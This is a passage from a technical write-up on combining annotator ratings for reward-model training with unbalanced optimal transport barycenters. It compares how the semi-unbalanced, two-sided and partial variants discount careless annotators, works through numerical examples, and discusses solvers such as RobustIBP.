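Dividing each p_i e^(−c_i/τ) by S turns these numbers into a probability distribution. The right-hand side equals τ times the KL divergence between the t_i and that distribution, minus τ log S. The divergence can't be negative, and it is zero when t_i = p_i e^(−c_i/τ)/S. The minimum cost is therefore

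semi-unbalanced cost = −τ log S.

In the two-sided problem, the total mass m = Σ t_i is also free. For a given m, the best plan has the same proportions as before, scaled by m, and the whole cost becomes

−τ m log S + 2τ (m log m − m + 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives log m = ½ log S, so the plan moves a total mass of √S. Substituting this back gives

two-sided cost = 2τ(1 − √S).

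This agrees with a general formula by Peyré that separates how much mass an unbalanced plan moves from how it arranges that mass.

As S approaches 0, −τ log S grows without limit, but 2τ(1 − √S) rises only to 2τ, the penalty for moving no mass. The table applies both formulas to annotators who each rate an item ten times, with a consensus of 4, squared cost and τ = 1.

| Ten answers | S | Ordinary cost | Semi-unbalanced cost | Two-sided cost |
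|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 4s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine 4s, one 1 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| Five 4s, five 1s | 0.500 | 4.5 | 0.693 | 0.586 |
| Ten 1s | 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 1.98 |

Semi-unbalanced transport makes the single slip almost harmless, and even five wrong answers out of ten have little effect, because the plan can take nearly all its mass from the 4s. It does not reduce the effect of the annotator with ten 1s, because the plan must take a full unit of mass and this annotator has mass only on 1.

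An annotator's influence on the consensus can be measured by how fast the cost changes as y shifts. If S′ is the derivative of S with respect to y, the semi-unbalanced cost changes at the rate −τS′/S and the two-sided cost at the rate −τS′/√S, which is √S times as large. The two-sided plan also moves a mass of √S, so an annotator with only 10% of their mass matched has 10% of the influence they would have under semi-unbalanced transport.

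The limit of 2τ exists because the total mass can shrink. Le and colleagues study a problem that relaxes both sides but fixes the plan's total mass at 1. Setting m = 1 in the derivation above gives −τ log S again, so relaxing the second side has no effect on a single-answer consensus unless the plan can also move less mass. Le and colleagues prefer to fix the total because they want an accurate plan between two corrupted distributions. In their example with bell curves containing 10% outliers, the plans with fixed mass recovered the original curves well and removed the bumps in the tails, while the totals of the plan with free mass differed considerably from both curves. Shrinkage is a drawback for that purpose, but when pooling feedback it reduces the influence of stray ratings.

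### The ratings 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1

If an annotator gives only the rating x, the match score is e^(−c(x,y)/τ), so the semi-unbalanced cost −τ log S is c(x, y). This also holds when the consensus is spread over several answers, because the plan must still move a full unit of mass and the KL divergence allows it to take mass only from the answer the annotator gave. With squared cost, semi-unbalanced pooling of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 therefore gives the ordinary mean of 3.6 for every τ.

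The two-sided cost of a single rating at distance d from the consensus is 2τ(1 − e^(−d²/(2τ))). The next table compares it with the ordinary squared cost for τ = 1. The pull is the rate at which the cost changes as the consensus moves.

| Distance | Ordinary cost | Ordinary pull | Two-sided cost | Two-sided pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.73 | 0.54 |
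| 3 | 9 | 6 | 1.98 | 0.07 |

The two-sided pull is strongest at a distance of √τ, which is one point here, and fades beyond that. An answer three points away pulls about a twentieth as hard as an answer one point away, whereas under ordinary squared cost it pulls three times as hard.

If the consensus must be a single answer, minimising the average two-sided cost means finding the y that satisfies

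y = Σ √S_k x_k / Σ √S_k,

where S_k is the match score of annotator k. This is a weighted mean in which the weights depend on the answer. For the five ratings and τ = 1, the solution is about 4.19. Each 4 has a weight of 0.98, the 5 has a weight of 0.72 and the 1 has a weight of 0.006. Deleting the 1 altogether would raise the result only to 4.20. The plain mean of the other four ratings is 4.25, and the two-sided result is lower mainly because the method also discounts the 5.

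The equation has another solution near 1.15, where the lone annotator has almost full weight and the other four have almost none. This solution is worse, with an average cost of 1.58 compared with 0.53 at 4.19, but a search that starts from 1 would stop there.

The result also depends on τ, and not in one direction.

| τ | Single-answer consensus |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.05 |
| 1 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 3.97 |
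| 100 | 3.61 |

At τ = 0.25, even the 5 is too far from the 4s to count for much, so the consensus is close to the most frequent rating. Raising τ to 1 gives the 5 more weight. At τ = 4, the 1 has a weight of about a third and pulls the consensus below 4, and at τ = 100 the result is almost the ordinary mean.

### When the consensus can spread out

Requiring a single answer is an extra restriction because a two-sided barycenter often doesn't settle on one. An ordinary barycenter of single ratings would do so anyway, apart from ties.

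Suppose the consensus puts mass ν_j on answer y_j, and annotator k gives only the rating x_k. The earlier derivation works with the roles of annotator and consensus exchanged, so the two-sided cost is 2τ(1 − √R_k), where

R_k = Σ ν_j e^(−c(x_k, y_j)/τ).

In *Hellinger-Kantorovich barycenter between Dirac measures*, Bonafini, Minevich and Schmitzer (2022) prove the corresponding formula for a closely related problem. Their ground cost uses a cosine and becomes infinite beyond a certain distance, and the barycenter's total mass can vary.

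Because of the square root, the consensus keeps some mass at a stray rating. If the consensus has no mass near 1, moving a small mass a there raises √R to about √a for the lone annotator and lowers it for each of the other four by an amount proportional to a. For small a, √a is much larger than a, so the move lowers the objective. With a = 0.01, for example, √R rises by about 0.1 for the lone annotator and falls by less than 0.02 in total for the other four.

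For the five ratings with squared cost and τ = 1, the best consensus has two parts:

| Location | Mass |
|---|---|
| 4.20 | 0.931 |
| 1.00 | 0.069 |

The raw labels put 20% on 1, so two-sided pooling cuts the stray rating's share by about two thirds. The mean of this consensus is 3.98, roughly midway between the ordinary mean of 3.6 and the single-answer result of 4.19. A developer who trains on the mean therefore gets much less protection from the spread-out consensus than from the single answer. Keeping only the larger part would avoid this but would also discard every distant opinion.

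An optimality test confirms the numbers. Bonafini and colleagues derive conditions that a barycenter must satisfy, and for a consensus with total mass 1 they take the following form. For each possible answer y, calculate

D(y) = Σ w_k e^(−c(x_k, y)/τ) / √R_k.

A consensus is optimal if D reaches its maximum at every answer that carries mass. Here D is 0.760 at both 4.20 and 1.00 and lower elsewhere, for example 0.72 at 4.5, 0.52 at 5 and 0.29 at 2. Because the problem is convex when the consensus can spread over several answers, no better solution exists. The average cost is 0.48, against 0.53 for the best single answer.

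Letting the total mass vary, as Bonafini and colleagues do, would leave the proportions unchanged but reduce the total to 0.58. This total is a useful measure of agreement because it equals 1 when all annotators give the same rating and falls as their ratings diverge.

If the consensus is restricted to whole numbers, the optimum puts 0.929 on 4, 0.071 on 1 and nothing on 5. Mass on 4 already matches the answer of 5 reasonably well, so 5 needs no mass of its own, but mass on 4 can't match the answer of 1. The pooled histogram therefore keeps the suspicious 1 and drops the plausible 5. Its mean is 3.79, only slightly better than 3.6.

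Whether ratings merge depends on τ. With squared cost and two equally weighted annotators, the consensus is a single answer if their ratings are at most √(2τ) apart. For τ = 1 this distance is 1.41 points, so ratings of 4 and 5 merge at 4.5, while 3 and 5 remain separate. In the five-rating example, the share near 1 is 9.1% when τ is close to zero and 6.9% at τ = 1. By τ = 4, the separate part has disappeared and the consensus is a single answer, 3.97, which the stray rating still shifts.

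*Barycenters for the Hellinger–Kantorovich distance over ℝᵈ* (2019) gives conditions under which single-point inputs have a single-point barycenter in the cosine version. Bonafini and colleagues find that when they let mass move farther, the parts of the barycenter don't simply merge one after another as in a standard clustering method. At some settings, several quite different barycenters are equally or almost equally good, so each part of the consensus doesn't necessarily represent a distinct camp of annotators.

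### A fixed fraction or a fixed price

The partial barycenter doesn't drop the 1, although partial transport seems the most direct way to do so. If κ = 0.8, each plan takes 0.8 from its annotator's distribution. The annotator who answered 1 has mass only on 1, so the plan takes all 0.8 from there. All the transport costs shrink by the same factor, so the consensus stays at 3.6. A fixed κ for each annotator can discount a slip among that annotator's own answers, but it cannot discount one annotator relative to another.

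Pooling the ratings before transport removes this difficulty. The five ratings form one histogram with 0.6 on 4, 0.2 on 5 and 0.2 on 1. If the developer looks for the single answer closest to 0.8 of this mass in squared distance, the plan leaves out the 1 and the answer is 4.25. With κ = 0.6, only the three 4s remain, as they would under the HelpSteer2 rule of keeping the three closest ratings. Pan and colleagues similarly apply κ to a whole dataset, not to each annotator. In their synthetic illustration, lowering κ towards the proportion of clean labels gradually removed the noisy ones, and none was left at κ = 0.6. The developer has to estimate this proportion, because a κ of 0.8 discards a fifth of the mass even if every label is good.

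A fixed penalty for unmatched mass avoids that problem. Peyré shows that partial transport between two distributions is equivalent to adding a penalty ρ for each unit left unmatched on either side. Leaving a unit unmatched on both sides adds 2ρ, so the plan moves it only if the transport cost is lower than that. For an annotator with one rating x, the cost of a consensus at y is then the smaller of c(x, y) and 2ρ. The fraction of mass moved can now differ between annotators, such as 1 for those who answered 4 or 5 and 0 for the one who answered 1.

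Cheng and Liu reach the same kind of cost without leaving any mass unmatched. They keep both marginals fixed and cap the ground distance, so moving mass beyond the cap adds nothing to the cost. With a cap of two points and squared cost, the largest cost is 4, and the five ratings give a consensus of exactly 4.25, with no influence from the 1. The consensus also has no separate part near 1, because the total cost is again an average over the consensus answers and is lowest when all the mass is on the answer with the lowest cost.

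The drawback is an abrupt threshold. The consensus stays at 4.25 whether the fifth annotator answers 1 or 2, but an answer of 3 counts fully and lowers it to 4. Cheng and Liu also point out that the cap prevents the objective from being strictly convex, so several barycenters may be equally good.

A fixed-κ barycenter may not be unique. Kitagawa and Pass prove uniqueness if the inputs have densities and κ is at least as large as the mass they all share, but histograms of ratings don't have densities, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For example, if every annotator puts half their mass on 4 and half on 5, then with κ = 0.5 a consensus on 4 and a consensus on 5 both have zero transport cost.

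Raising κ to include more of the feedback can also exclude answers that previously counted. In partial transport between two distributions, mass that the plan uses at one κ remains in use at any larger κ, but Kitagawa and Pass give counterexamples for barycenters. *Particle method for a nonlinear multimarginal optimal transport problem* (2026) notes that the partial barycenter can drop previously used mass even with two inputs, and reports that its numerical method often stopped at poor solutions.

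### Two options: from squared shares to majority vote

For pairwise choices, the two-sided barycenter has an explicit formula. Suppose a share s of the annotators picks A and the rest pick B, all with equal weight. The consensus gives A the probability q. With unit cost, let ε = e^(−1/τ), the factor by which a match between different options counts for less than an exact match. The annotators who picked A then have R = q + ε(1 − q), and those who picked B have R = 1 − q + εq. Minimising the average cost 2τ(1 − √R) means maximising

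s √(q + ε(1 − q)) + (1 − s) √(1 − q + εq).

When τ is very small, ε is practically zero and the expression becomes s√q + (1 − s)√(1 − q). Its derivative is zero when s/√q = (1 − s)/√(1 − q). Squaring both sides gives q/(1 − q) = s²/(1 − s)², and therefore

q = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

Two-sided pooling thus squares the shares and rescales them to add up to 1. A 3–2 vote gives A a probability of 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, instead of the 0.6 from linear pooling. This reduces the minority's share from 40% to 31%, whether its members were careless or sincere.

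The same rule extends to annotators who state probabilities and to any number of answers. Peyré proves that as τ approaches zero, the two-sided cost divided by τ approaches the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√μ(x) − √ν(x))². Minimising its weighted sum gives a consensus proportional to

(w₁√μ₁(x) + … + w_K√μ_K(x))².

The ground cost no longer appears in this formula. For the five ratings, the formula puts mass 0.82 on 4 and 0.09 each on 5 and 1, so it discounts the 5 and the 1 equally even though the 5 is one point from the majority rating and the 1 is three points away. A developer who sets τ too low therefore loses the sensitivity to distance that was the reason for using transport.

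For larger τ, setting the derivative of the full two-option expression to zero gives

q = [(1 + ε) s² / (s² + (1 − s)²) − ε] / (1 − ε),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose s is above one half. The formula reaches 1 when ε = ((1 − s)/s)². Since ε = e^(−1/τ), this happens at

τ = 1 / (2 ln(s/(1 − s))).

At this value and above, the consensus puts everything on A, as majority vote does.

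| Share choosing A | Consensus on A, τ near 0 | Consensus on A, τ = 0.5 | Majority vote from τ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.36 |

Clear majorities become unanimous at lower values of τ than narrow ones do. At τ = 0.5, a 4–1 vote gives the same result as a 5–0 vote, while a 3–2 vote still leaves B a quarter of the mass.

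For a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, linear pooling sets a target score gap of ln(s/(1 − s)) between the two responses. Two-sided pooling with very small τ sets a target gap of ln(s²/(1 − s)²), which is exactly twice as large. For a 3–2 vote, the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.81. If every item has the same number of votes, doubling all the target gaps leaves their order unchanged, so two-sided pooling of pairwise choices makes the training targets more confident without changing which response has the higher target score.

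## Which careless annotators are discounted

Relaxed transport can discount some of an annotator's answers relative to the others, or discount the annotator as a whole. Semi-unbalanced pooling does only the first, while two-sided pooling does both. The difference hardly matters for an annotator who makes occasional mistakes, but matters a great deal for one who always clicks the same answer.

### A corrected answer and a weight

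With squared cost, the earlier formulas for an annotator's pull on a single-answer consensus y take a simple form. Let

m = Σ p_i x_i e^(−(x_i−y)²/τ) / S

be the annotator's mean after the plan has reweighted their answers. Differentiating the match score S gives S′ = 2S(m − y)/τ. Ordinary transport pulls the consensus at the rate 2(y − mean), semi-unbalanced transport at 2(y − m), and two-sided transport at 2√S(y − m). Semi-unbalanced pooling therefore treats the annotator as if they had answered m, and two-sided pooling also multiplies their influence by √S.

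The table applies this to an item with a consensus of 4 on a five-point scale, with τ = 1.

| Annotator | Ordinary mean | Mean after reweighting | Two-sided weight √S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (4) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Slips to 1 a tenth of the time | 3.7 | 4.00 | 0.95 |
| Clicks uniformly at random | 3.0 | 3.98 | 0.59 |
| Reverses the scale (2) | 2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
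| Always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.61 |

Reweighting removes the slips almost completely. It also makes the random clicker nearly harmless, because most of the clicker's reweighted mass is on the 4s, and the 3s and 5s balance each other. This balance fails at the ends of the scale: if the consensus is 5, the clicker has some 4s but no 6s to offset them, and the reweighted mean is 4.71. When four careful annotators answer 5 and the fifth clicks at random, semi-unbalanced pooling gives 4.94 and the ordinary barycenter gives 4.6.

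The weight √S measures how close an annotator is to the consensus, not how careful they are. When the consensus is 4, an honest annotator who gives 3 and 5 a probability of one half each has a weight of 0.61, almost the same as the random clicker's 0.59. The low weight does no harm on this item, because the honest annotator's reweighted mean is exactly 4, but a developer shouldn't read √S as a reliability score.

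### When the annotator clicks only once

The rows for slips and random clicking assume that the developer knows the annotator's whole distribution on the item. With one rating per item, the developer sees only a 1 or a 4, not a distribution with a tenth of its mass on 1. Semi-unbalanced pooling then has nothing to reweight, so it gives the ordinary mean.

Averaged over many such items with a consensus of 4, a random clicker who rates each item once pulls the consensus down at a rate of 2.0 under both ordinary and semi-unbalanced transport, and 0.12 under two-sided transport. The annotator who slips a tenth of the time pulls it down at a rate of 0.6 under the first two and 0.007 under two-sided transport.

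Even a few repeated answers per annotator would be enough for reweighting to have some effect. A random clicker has a 60% chance of giving at least one answer within a point of 4 after one click, 84% after two and 94% after three. But repeats are expensive, and the money might be better spent on more annotators.

### Straightliners

Repeating questions doesn't help discount a straightliner, who gives the same answer every time. Reweighting identical answers leaves their mean unchanged, so semi-unbalanced pooling doesn't reduce the straightliner's influence at any value of τ. If four careful annotators answer 4 and a straightliner answers 1, the semi-unbalanced consensus is 3.4, the ordinary mean.

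Two-sided pooling gives 3.99 if the consensus must be a single answer. The protection is weaker if the consensus can spread over several answers, because 5.9% of its mass then stays at 1 and its mean is 3.82. The same share follows from a result in *Barycenters for the Hellinger–Kantorovich distance over ℝᵈ*, which applies when two answers are too far apart for its cosine cost to allow transport between them. If the answers have weights λ₁ and λ₂, the barycenter keeps masses of λ₁² and λ₂² at them. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give masses of 0.64 and 0.04, and 0.04 is 5.9% of the total. The paper also proves, under a mild condition, that no single-answer input vanishes from the barycenter.

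Bonafini and colleagues derive how much mass the plan moves for a single-answer annotator. For the straightliner in this example, it moves √0.059, or about 0.24, compared with 0.01 when the consensus was a single answer. It moves more here because the spread-out consensus has a small lump of mass at 1, near the straightliner's answer.

A straightliner who always answers 5 is harder to discount. Two-sided pooling of four 4s and a 5 gives 4.15, barely better than the 4.2 from ordinary pooling. A 5 next to several 4s looks like a reasonable opinion, and on this item a careless 5 is identical to a sincere one.

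The next table shows a straightliner who answers 4 on all five items. Four careful annotators also rate each item and always answer correctly.

| Correct rating | Ordinary or semi-unbalanced | Two-sided, single answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.85 |

Two-sided pooling is closer to the correct rating in every row where the methods differ. But the ordinary mean shrinks all the gaps to 0.8, which preserves the order of the items and their relative spacing, so a developer could undo the shrinkage by rescaling. Two-sided pooling leaves uneven gaps, about 1.07 at the bottom of the scale and 0.85 at the top.

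That advantage disappears if the straightliner rates only some of the items, as is usual. Suppose response X gets four 2s from careful annotators and a 4 from the straightliner, while response Y gets 2, 2, 2 and 3 from careful annotators and no rating from the straightliner. The ordinary means are 2.4 and 2.25, so X ranks higher even though the careful annotators rated Y higher. Two-sided pooling gives 2.08 and 2.20, which correctly ranks Y first.

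### The case for relaxing only the annotators' side

These results cast doubt on the argument that only the inputs need relaxing, which assumes that each input is mostly sound. That was true of the synthetic data Gazdieva and colleagues used to test their method, where outliers made up 5% of the affected inputs. But a straightliner's distribution has no sound part to recover, except on items where the habitual answer happens to be correct.

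I would not conclude that relaxing only the inputs is a mistake, though.

Semi-unbalanced pooling weights every annotator equally, so an honest annotator who is torn between 3 and 5 keeps full weight, as does a strict annotator whose ratings are all a point low. Two-sided pooling discounts both of them for their distance from the consensus, and it treats a straightliner's 1 the same as a 1 that an annotator chose carefully.

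A developer can also keep the semi-unbalanced cost and set a separate weight for each annotator. In the example with four 4s and a straightliner's 1, cutting the straightliner's weight to a tenth of the others' moves the consensus from 3.4 to 3.93. The barycenter formulas take these weights as inputs, so the developer has to base them on other information, such as the annotator's record on other items. That record makes straightlining much easier to recognise, because a careful annotator might well give a single 1 but is unlikely to give five hundred in a row.

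### What histograms over many items miss

One way to use that record is to compare each annotator's histogram over many items with the consensus histogram. This detects straightliners but misses other faults entirely. In the table, the correct ratings of five items are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the consensus histogram has a fifth of its mass on each answer.

| Annotator | Answers | Mean squared error on the items | Transport cost between histograms |
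|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always answers 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Shuffles answers between items | 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reverses the scale | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 0 |

The two annotators with the largest errors, the shuffler and the reverser, have perfect histograms, even though the shuffler's answers have no correlation with the correct ones and the reverser's have a correlation of −1. Relaxing the transport problem makes no difference for them, because the plan can leave all the mass in place at zero transport cost. With two-sided transport, the plan includes the full mass for both annotators, but only 0.59 for the straightliner. The strict annotator, who puts the items in nearly the right order, has a worse histogram than the shuffler.

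When every annotator reverses the scale, Raban spreads the true qualities evenly, so the histograms satisfy the assumption about the common scale exactly.

Reversing the scale leaves the histogram unchanged only when the histogram is symmetric. If the correct ratings are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, a scale reverser answers 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the transport cost between the two histograms is 6. A developer whose items are mostly good therefore has some chance of spotting reversers from their histograms. Shufflers can't be spotted this way, because shuffling leaves any histogram unchanged.

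In a large group, Raban's statistic for agreement on the scale also fails to detect annotators who reverse it. In the simulation where a quarter of annotators do so, the formulas give about 0.94 for agreement on the scale, with or without the reversals, while agreement on the ratings falls from 0.94 to about 0.24. When agreement is high on the scale but low on the ratings, as in the anime data, a developer therefore has reason to look at the individual items, but can't tell from the two statistics whether people answered carelessly or had different tastes.

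### When inattentive annotators share a default

Two-sided pooling avoids the problem with histograms because it works item by item, but it relies on careless answers being far from the consensus. Annotators who make the same mistake can become the consensus. Suppose the correct rating is 3 and some of five annotators misread the guidelines and answer 5. If two answer 5, the ordinary mean is 3.8 and the two-sided single answer is 3.27, which is much closer to the correct rating. If three answer 5, the mean is 4.2 and the two-sided answer is 4.73, because the method now discounts the two careful annotators.

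Inattentive annotators can avoid being discounted without being a majority if the careful ones disagree with each other. The inattentive ones may all pick the middle of the scale, while those who read the response give a range of answers. The next table adds three such ratings of 3 to two sets of careful ratings with the same mean.

| Ratings | Ordinary mean | Two-sided, single answer |
|---|---|---|
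| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 and three default 3s | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| 2, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 4.68 |
| 2, 4, 5, 5 and three default 3s | 3.57 | 3.26 |

When the careful annotators agree, two-sided pooling does about as well as the mean. When their ratings are spread out, the three defaults move the two-sided consensus by 1.4 points and the mean by only 0.43. Two-sided pooling gives each default rating, entered without reading the response, a weight of 0.97 in the final result, but gives each 5 from a careful annotator a weight of only 0.22.

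Letting the consensus spread out helps only a little. About three quarters of its mass then lies at 3.0 and the rest near 4.7, with a mean of 3.44. Linear pooling would put 43% on 3 and 29% on 5, so a developer would see much more of the careful annotators' enthusiasm there.

Changing τ doesn't solve the problem either. The single-answer consensus is close to the default 3 for very small τ, 3.54 at τ = 4, and close to the ordinary mean of 3.57 for very large τ. In this example, the developer would do better not to discount distant answers at all.

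## Computing the barycenter and choosing how much to discount

To use these methods, a developer needs a solver and must choose τ and a few other settings. Le and colleagues provide RobustIBP, a solver for the semi-unbalanced barycenter when all annotators and the consensus share one fixed list of answers. It extends the iterative Bregman projections (IBP) that *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) applied to the ordinary barycenter.

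### How RobustIBP works

The inputs are the annotators' histograms p_k and weights w_k, the ground costs, τ, the number of updates and an entropic parameter η. The entropic parameter adds the term η Σ T_ij (log T_ij − 1) to each annotator's cost. This term is smaller when the plan spreads its mass out, and it gives every update an explicit formula. Each plan then has the form

T_ij = U_i e^(−c(x_i, y_j)/η) V_j,

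with one factor U_i for each row and one factor V_j for each column. All factors start at 1, and the algorithm alternates between two updates.

- **Rows.** For each annotator, let a_i = Σ_j e^(−c(x_i, y_j)/η) V_j and set U_i = (p_i / a_i)^(τ/(τ+η)). With an exponent of 1, the row totals would equal the annotator's histogram exactly, as in ordinary IBP. The smaller exponent goes only part of the way, which is how the algorithm relaxes the marginal.
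- **Columns.** For each annotator k, let b_kj = Σ_i U_i e^(−c(x_i, y_j)/η). The shared column total g_j is the weighted geometric mean of these sums, b_1j^(w₁) × … × b_Kj^(w_K). Setting V_j = g_j / b_kj gives every plan the column totals g.

The algorithm stops after a preset number of updates, which should be even so that a column update comes last and the plans agree on the consensus. It then divides each plan by its total mass. The updates solve a version of the problem in which the total mass need not be 1, and Le and colleagues prove that this division gives the solution for a total of 1.

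For example, let the answers be 1, 2 and 3, and let two equally weighted annotators rate the same item five times each. The first always answers 3, while the second answers 3 four times and slips to 1 once. With squared cost, τ = 1 and η = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3, and e^(−c/η) is 1 for the same answer, 0.135 for a neighbouring one and 0.0003 for one two steps away. The first round gives:

| Quantity for answers 1, 2, 3 | First annotator | Second annotator |
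|---|---|---|
| Histogram p | 0, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0, 0.8 |
| Row sums a | 1.136, 1.271, 1.136 | 1.136, 1.271, 1.136 |
| Row factors U | 0, 0, 0.919 | 0.314, 0, 0.792 |
| Column sums b | 0.0003, 0.124, 0.919 | 0.314, 0.150, 0.792 |
| Shared column totals g | 0.010, 0.136, 0.853 | 0.010, 0.136, 0.853 |

The 0.314 is (0.2/1.136)^(2/3), and the 0.853 is √(0.919 × 0.792). After a second round, the column totals are 0.019, 0.184 and 0.850. They add up to 1.05, and dividing by that sum gives a consensus of 0.018, 0.174 and 0.807. Further rounds lead to a consensus of 0.021, 0.188 and 0.791, with a mean of 2.77.

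Without smoothing, the ordinary barycenter puts 0.2 on answer 2 and 0.8 on answer 3, with a mean of 2.80, while the semi-unbalanced barycenter puts only 0.033 on answer 2 and the rest on answer 3, with a mean of 2.97. The relaxation does discount the slip, but smoothing with η = 0.5 more than cancels the benefit.

### Why every annotator keeps the same total mass

Since all plans have the same column totals g, they have the same total mass. One annotator's disagreement with the others can shrink this total, but it shrinks equally for every annotator, and the final division restores it to 1. For the single ratings 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 on a whole-number scale, the common total without smoothing is e^(−2/τ). This is 0.14 for τ = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for τ = 0.1, but the consensus is 4 in both cases. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), which also includes a semi-unbalanced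 method, warns that the barycenter can end up with no mass if its mass constraint is dropped.

A two-sided solver needs a different column update. In *Stabilized Sparse Scaling Algorithms for Entropy Regularized Transport Problems* (2016), which computes barycenters of this kind, the row updates are separate for each input and the column update links them. With KL penalties of equal strength on both sides, and with the consensus free to have any total mass, the link works out as

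g_j = (w₁ b_1j^α + … + w_K b_Kj^α)^(1/α), where α = η/(τ+η).

The column totals of annotator k's plan are then b_kj^α g_j^(1−α), which can differ between annotators. The consensus g is the weighted arithmetic mean of these totals, so an annotator whose plan carries little mass contributes little. As τ grows, α approaches zero, the formula for g approaches the geometric mean used by RobustIBP, and the plans' column totals become equal again.

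If the consensus must be a single answer, the developer can calculate the average two-sided cost, 2τ(1 − √S), for every y from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.01 and choose the y with the lowest average, without using a transport solver. Checking every value also avoids the poor solution near a stray rating.

### Running time with two annotators and with more

For two distributions over n answers, Le and colleagues prove that RobustIBP comes within ε of the minimum objective value in time proportional to n²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for ordinary IBP is n²/ε². Halving ε therefore doubles the bound for RobustIBP but quadruples it for IBP. *Fast and Large-Scale Unbalanced Optimal Transport via its Semi-Dual* (2026) notes the same improvement for two-sided transport between two distributions.

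Relaxation helps because each row update multiplies the remaining error by at most τ/(τ+η). However, the theorem requires a very small η, about 0.002 for five answers with τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, so reducing the error a thousandfold can take about 3,600 rounds. This is still fast on tables with 25 entries.

The proof fails for three or more annotators because the column update can enlarge the bound on the error. With K equally weighted annotators, the bound can grow by a factor of 2 − 2/K, which is 1 for two annotators and 1.6 for five. For five annotators, the argument guarantees that each round shrinks the error only if η exceeds 0.6τ, which is far too much smoothing. Le and colleagues conjectured that the fast rate holds anyway, and it did in their simulations with three and ten distributions.

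Nobody appears to have published a proof as of December 2026, although several results come close:

- *On Robust Wasserstein Barycenter* (2023) achieves a time of Kn²/ε for any number K of distributions, but for a partial-transport barycenter, which it rewrites as a linear program.
- Peyré (2026), in *Robust Sublinear Convergence Rates for Iterative Bregman Projections*, proves a general rate for alternating KL projections: after k rounds, the error in the objective is at most proportional to 1/k. The theorem covers exact linear constraints, whereas RobustIBP replaces some of these with penalties.
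- *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis* (2026) settles the rate for ordinary transport between two distributions and lists the unbalanced and multi-marginal versions as open.

The gap concerns only speed, since the updates converge for any number of annotators. It hardly matters for rating scales, because five annotators and five answers give only 125 plan entries. A general convex solver can solve a problem this small without smoothing, and Le and colleagues used one to compute their reference solutions. Specialised methods become useful for much longer lists of answers. For example, *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) solves unbalanced problems with 25,000 points, and *Faster Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2022) speeds up the scaling updates and adds a method for distributions on a line.

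### Continuous answers and Gaussian summaries

RobustIBP needs a list of possible answers, which isn't practical if each answer is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Gazdieva and colleagues instead train two neural networks for each input distribution: a map T_k, which sends a sample x to a point in the consensus, and a potential f_k, which assigns a number to each point in the consensus. The weighted sum of all the potentials must be the same at every point.

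Training alternates between the maps T_k and the potentials f_k. The maps train for several steps to minimise c(x, T_k(x)) − f_k(T_k(x)), the transport cost minus the potential at the destination. The potentials then take one step to increase the overall objective, which is why this is called a max-min method. With a KL penalty, a sample for which the lowest value of this difference is h has a relative weight of e^(−h/τ), so samples that fit badly get little weight. To draw new points from the consensus, the developer accepts fresh samples with probability proportional to these weights and passes the accepted ones through the maps.

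The guarantees are weaker than those for a short list of answers. Gazdieva and colleagues bound the error of the learned plans under a convexity condition, but acknowledge that it need not hold in practice. They also note that optimal potentials can be compatible with incorrect maps, a known problem with neural transport solvers. Pooling feedback would require this method only if each annotator, or group of annotators, supplied many complex answers, such as rewritten responses that a model had turned into vectors. For a slider from 0 to 100, a list of 101 answers is enough.

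*On Barycenter Computation* summarises each input by a Gaussian distribution, which has only a mean and a covariance matrix. This could suit a developer who collects many ratings per annotator on several attributes and wants to combine the patterns of variation. The paper offers two algorithms:

- **Exact Geodesic Gradient Descent** computes the exact gradient of the semi-unbalanced objective and moves the consensus covariance along a curve on which it remains a valid covariance matrix.
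- **Hybrid Gradient Descent** first replaces each annotator's covariance with the version that the relaxed plan would use, and then takes an ordinary barycenter step towards these adjusted matrices.

Both the exact method and the hybrid method stop when the objective barely changes or after a set number of steps. The exact method converges at a geometric rate that doesn't depend on the number of attributes, if the eigenvalues of the matrices stay within fixed bounds. The proof for the hybrid method gives no rate.

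In one dimension, the adjustment is easy to calculate. With τ = 1 and a consensus standard deviation of 1, the hybrid method treats an annotator whose standard deviation is 3 as if their standard deviation were 1.31. If four annotators have a standard deviation of 1 and a fifth has 3, the consensus standard deviation is 1.14, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary barycenter.

The method's treatment of means is more worrying. In one dimension, the paper's formula makes the consensus mean a weighted average in which an annotator with standard deviation s has a weight proportional to τ/(τ + 2s²). This weight doesn't depend on how far the annotator's mean is from the consensus. With τ = 1, a careful annotator with a standard deviation of 1 has a relative weight of 0.33, while a near-straightliner with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a relative weight of 0.98. The method therefore favours straightliners,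 who are one of the main kinds of careless annotator.

### Costs and a first range for τ

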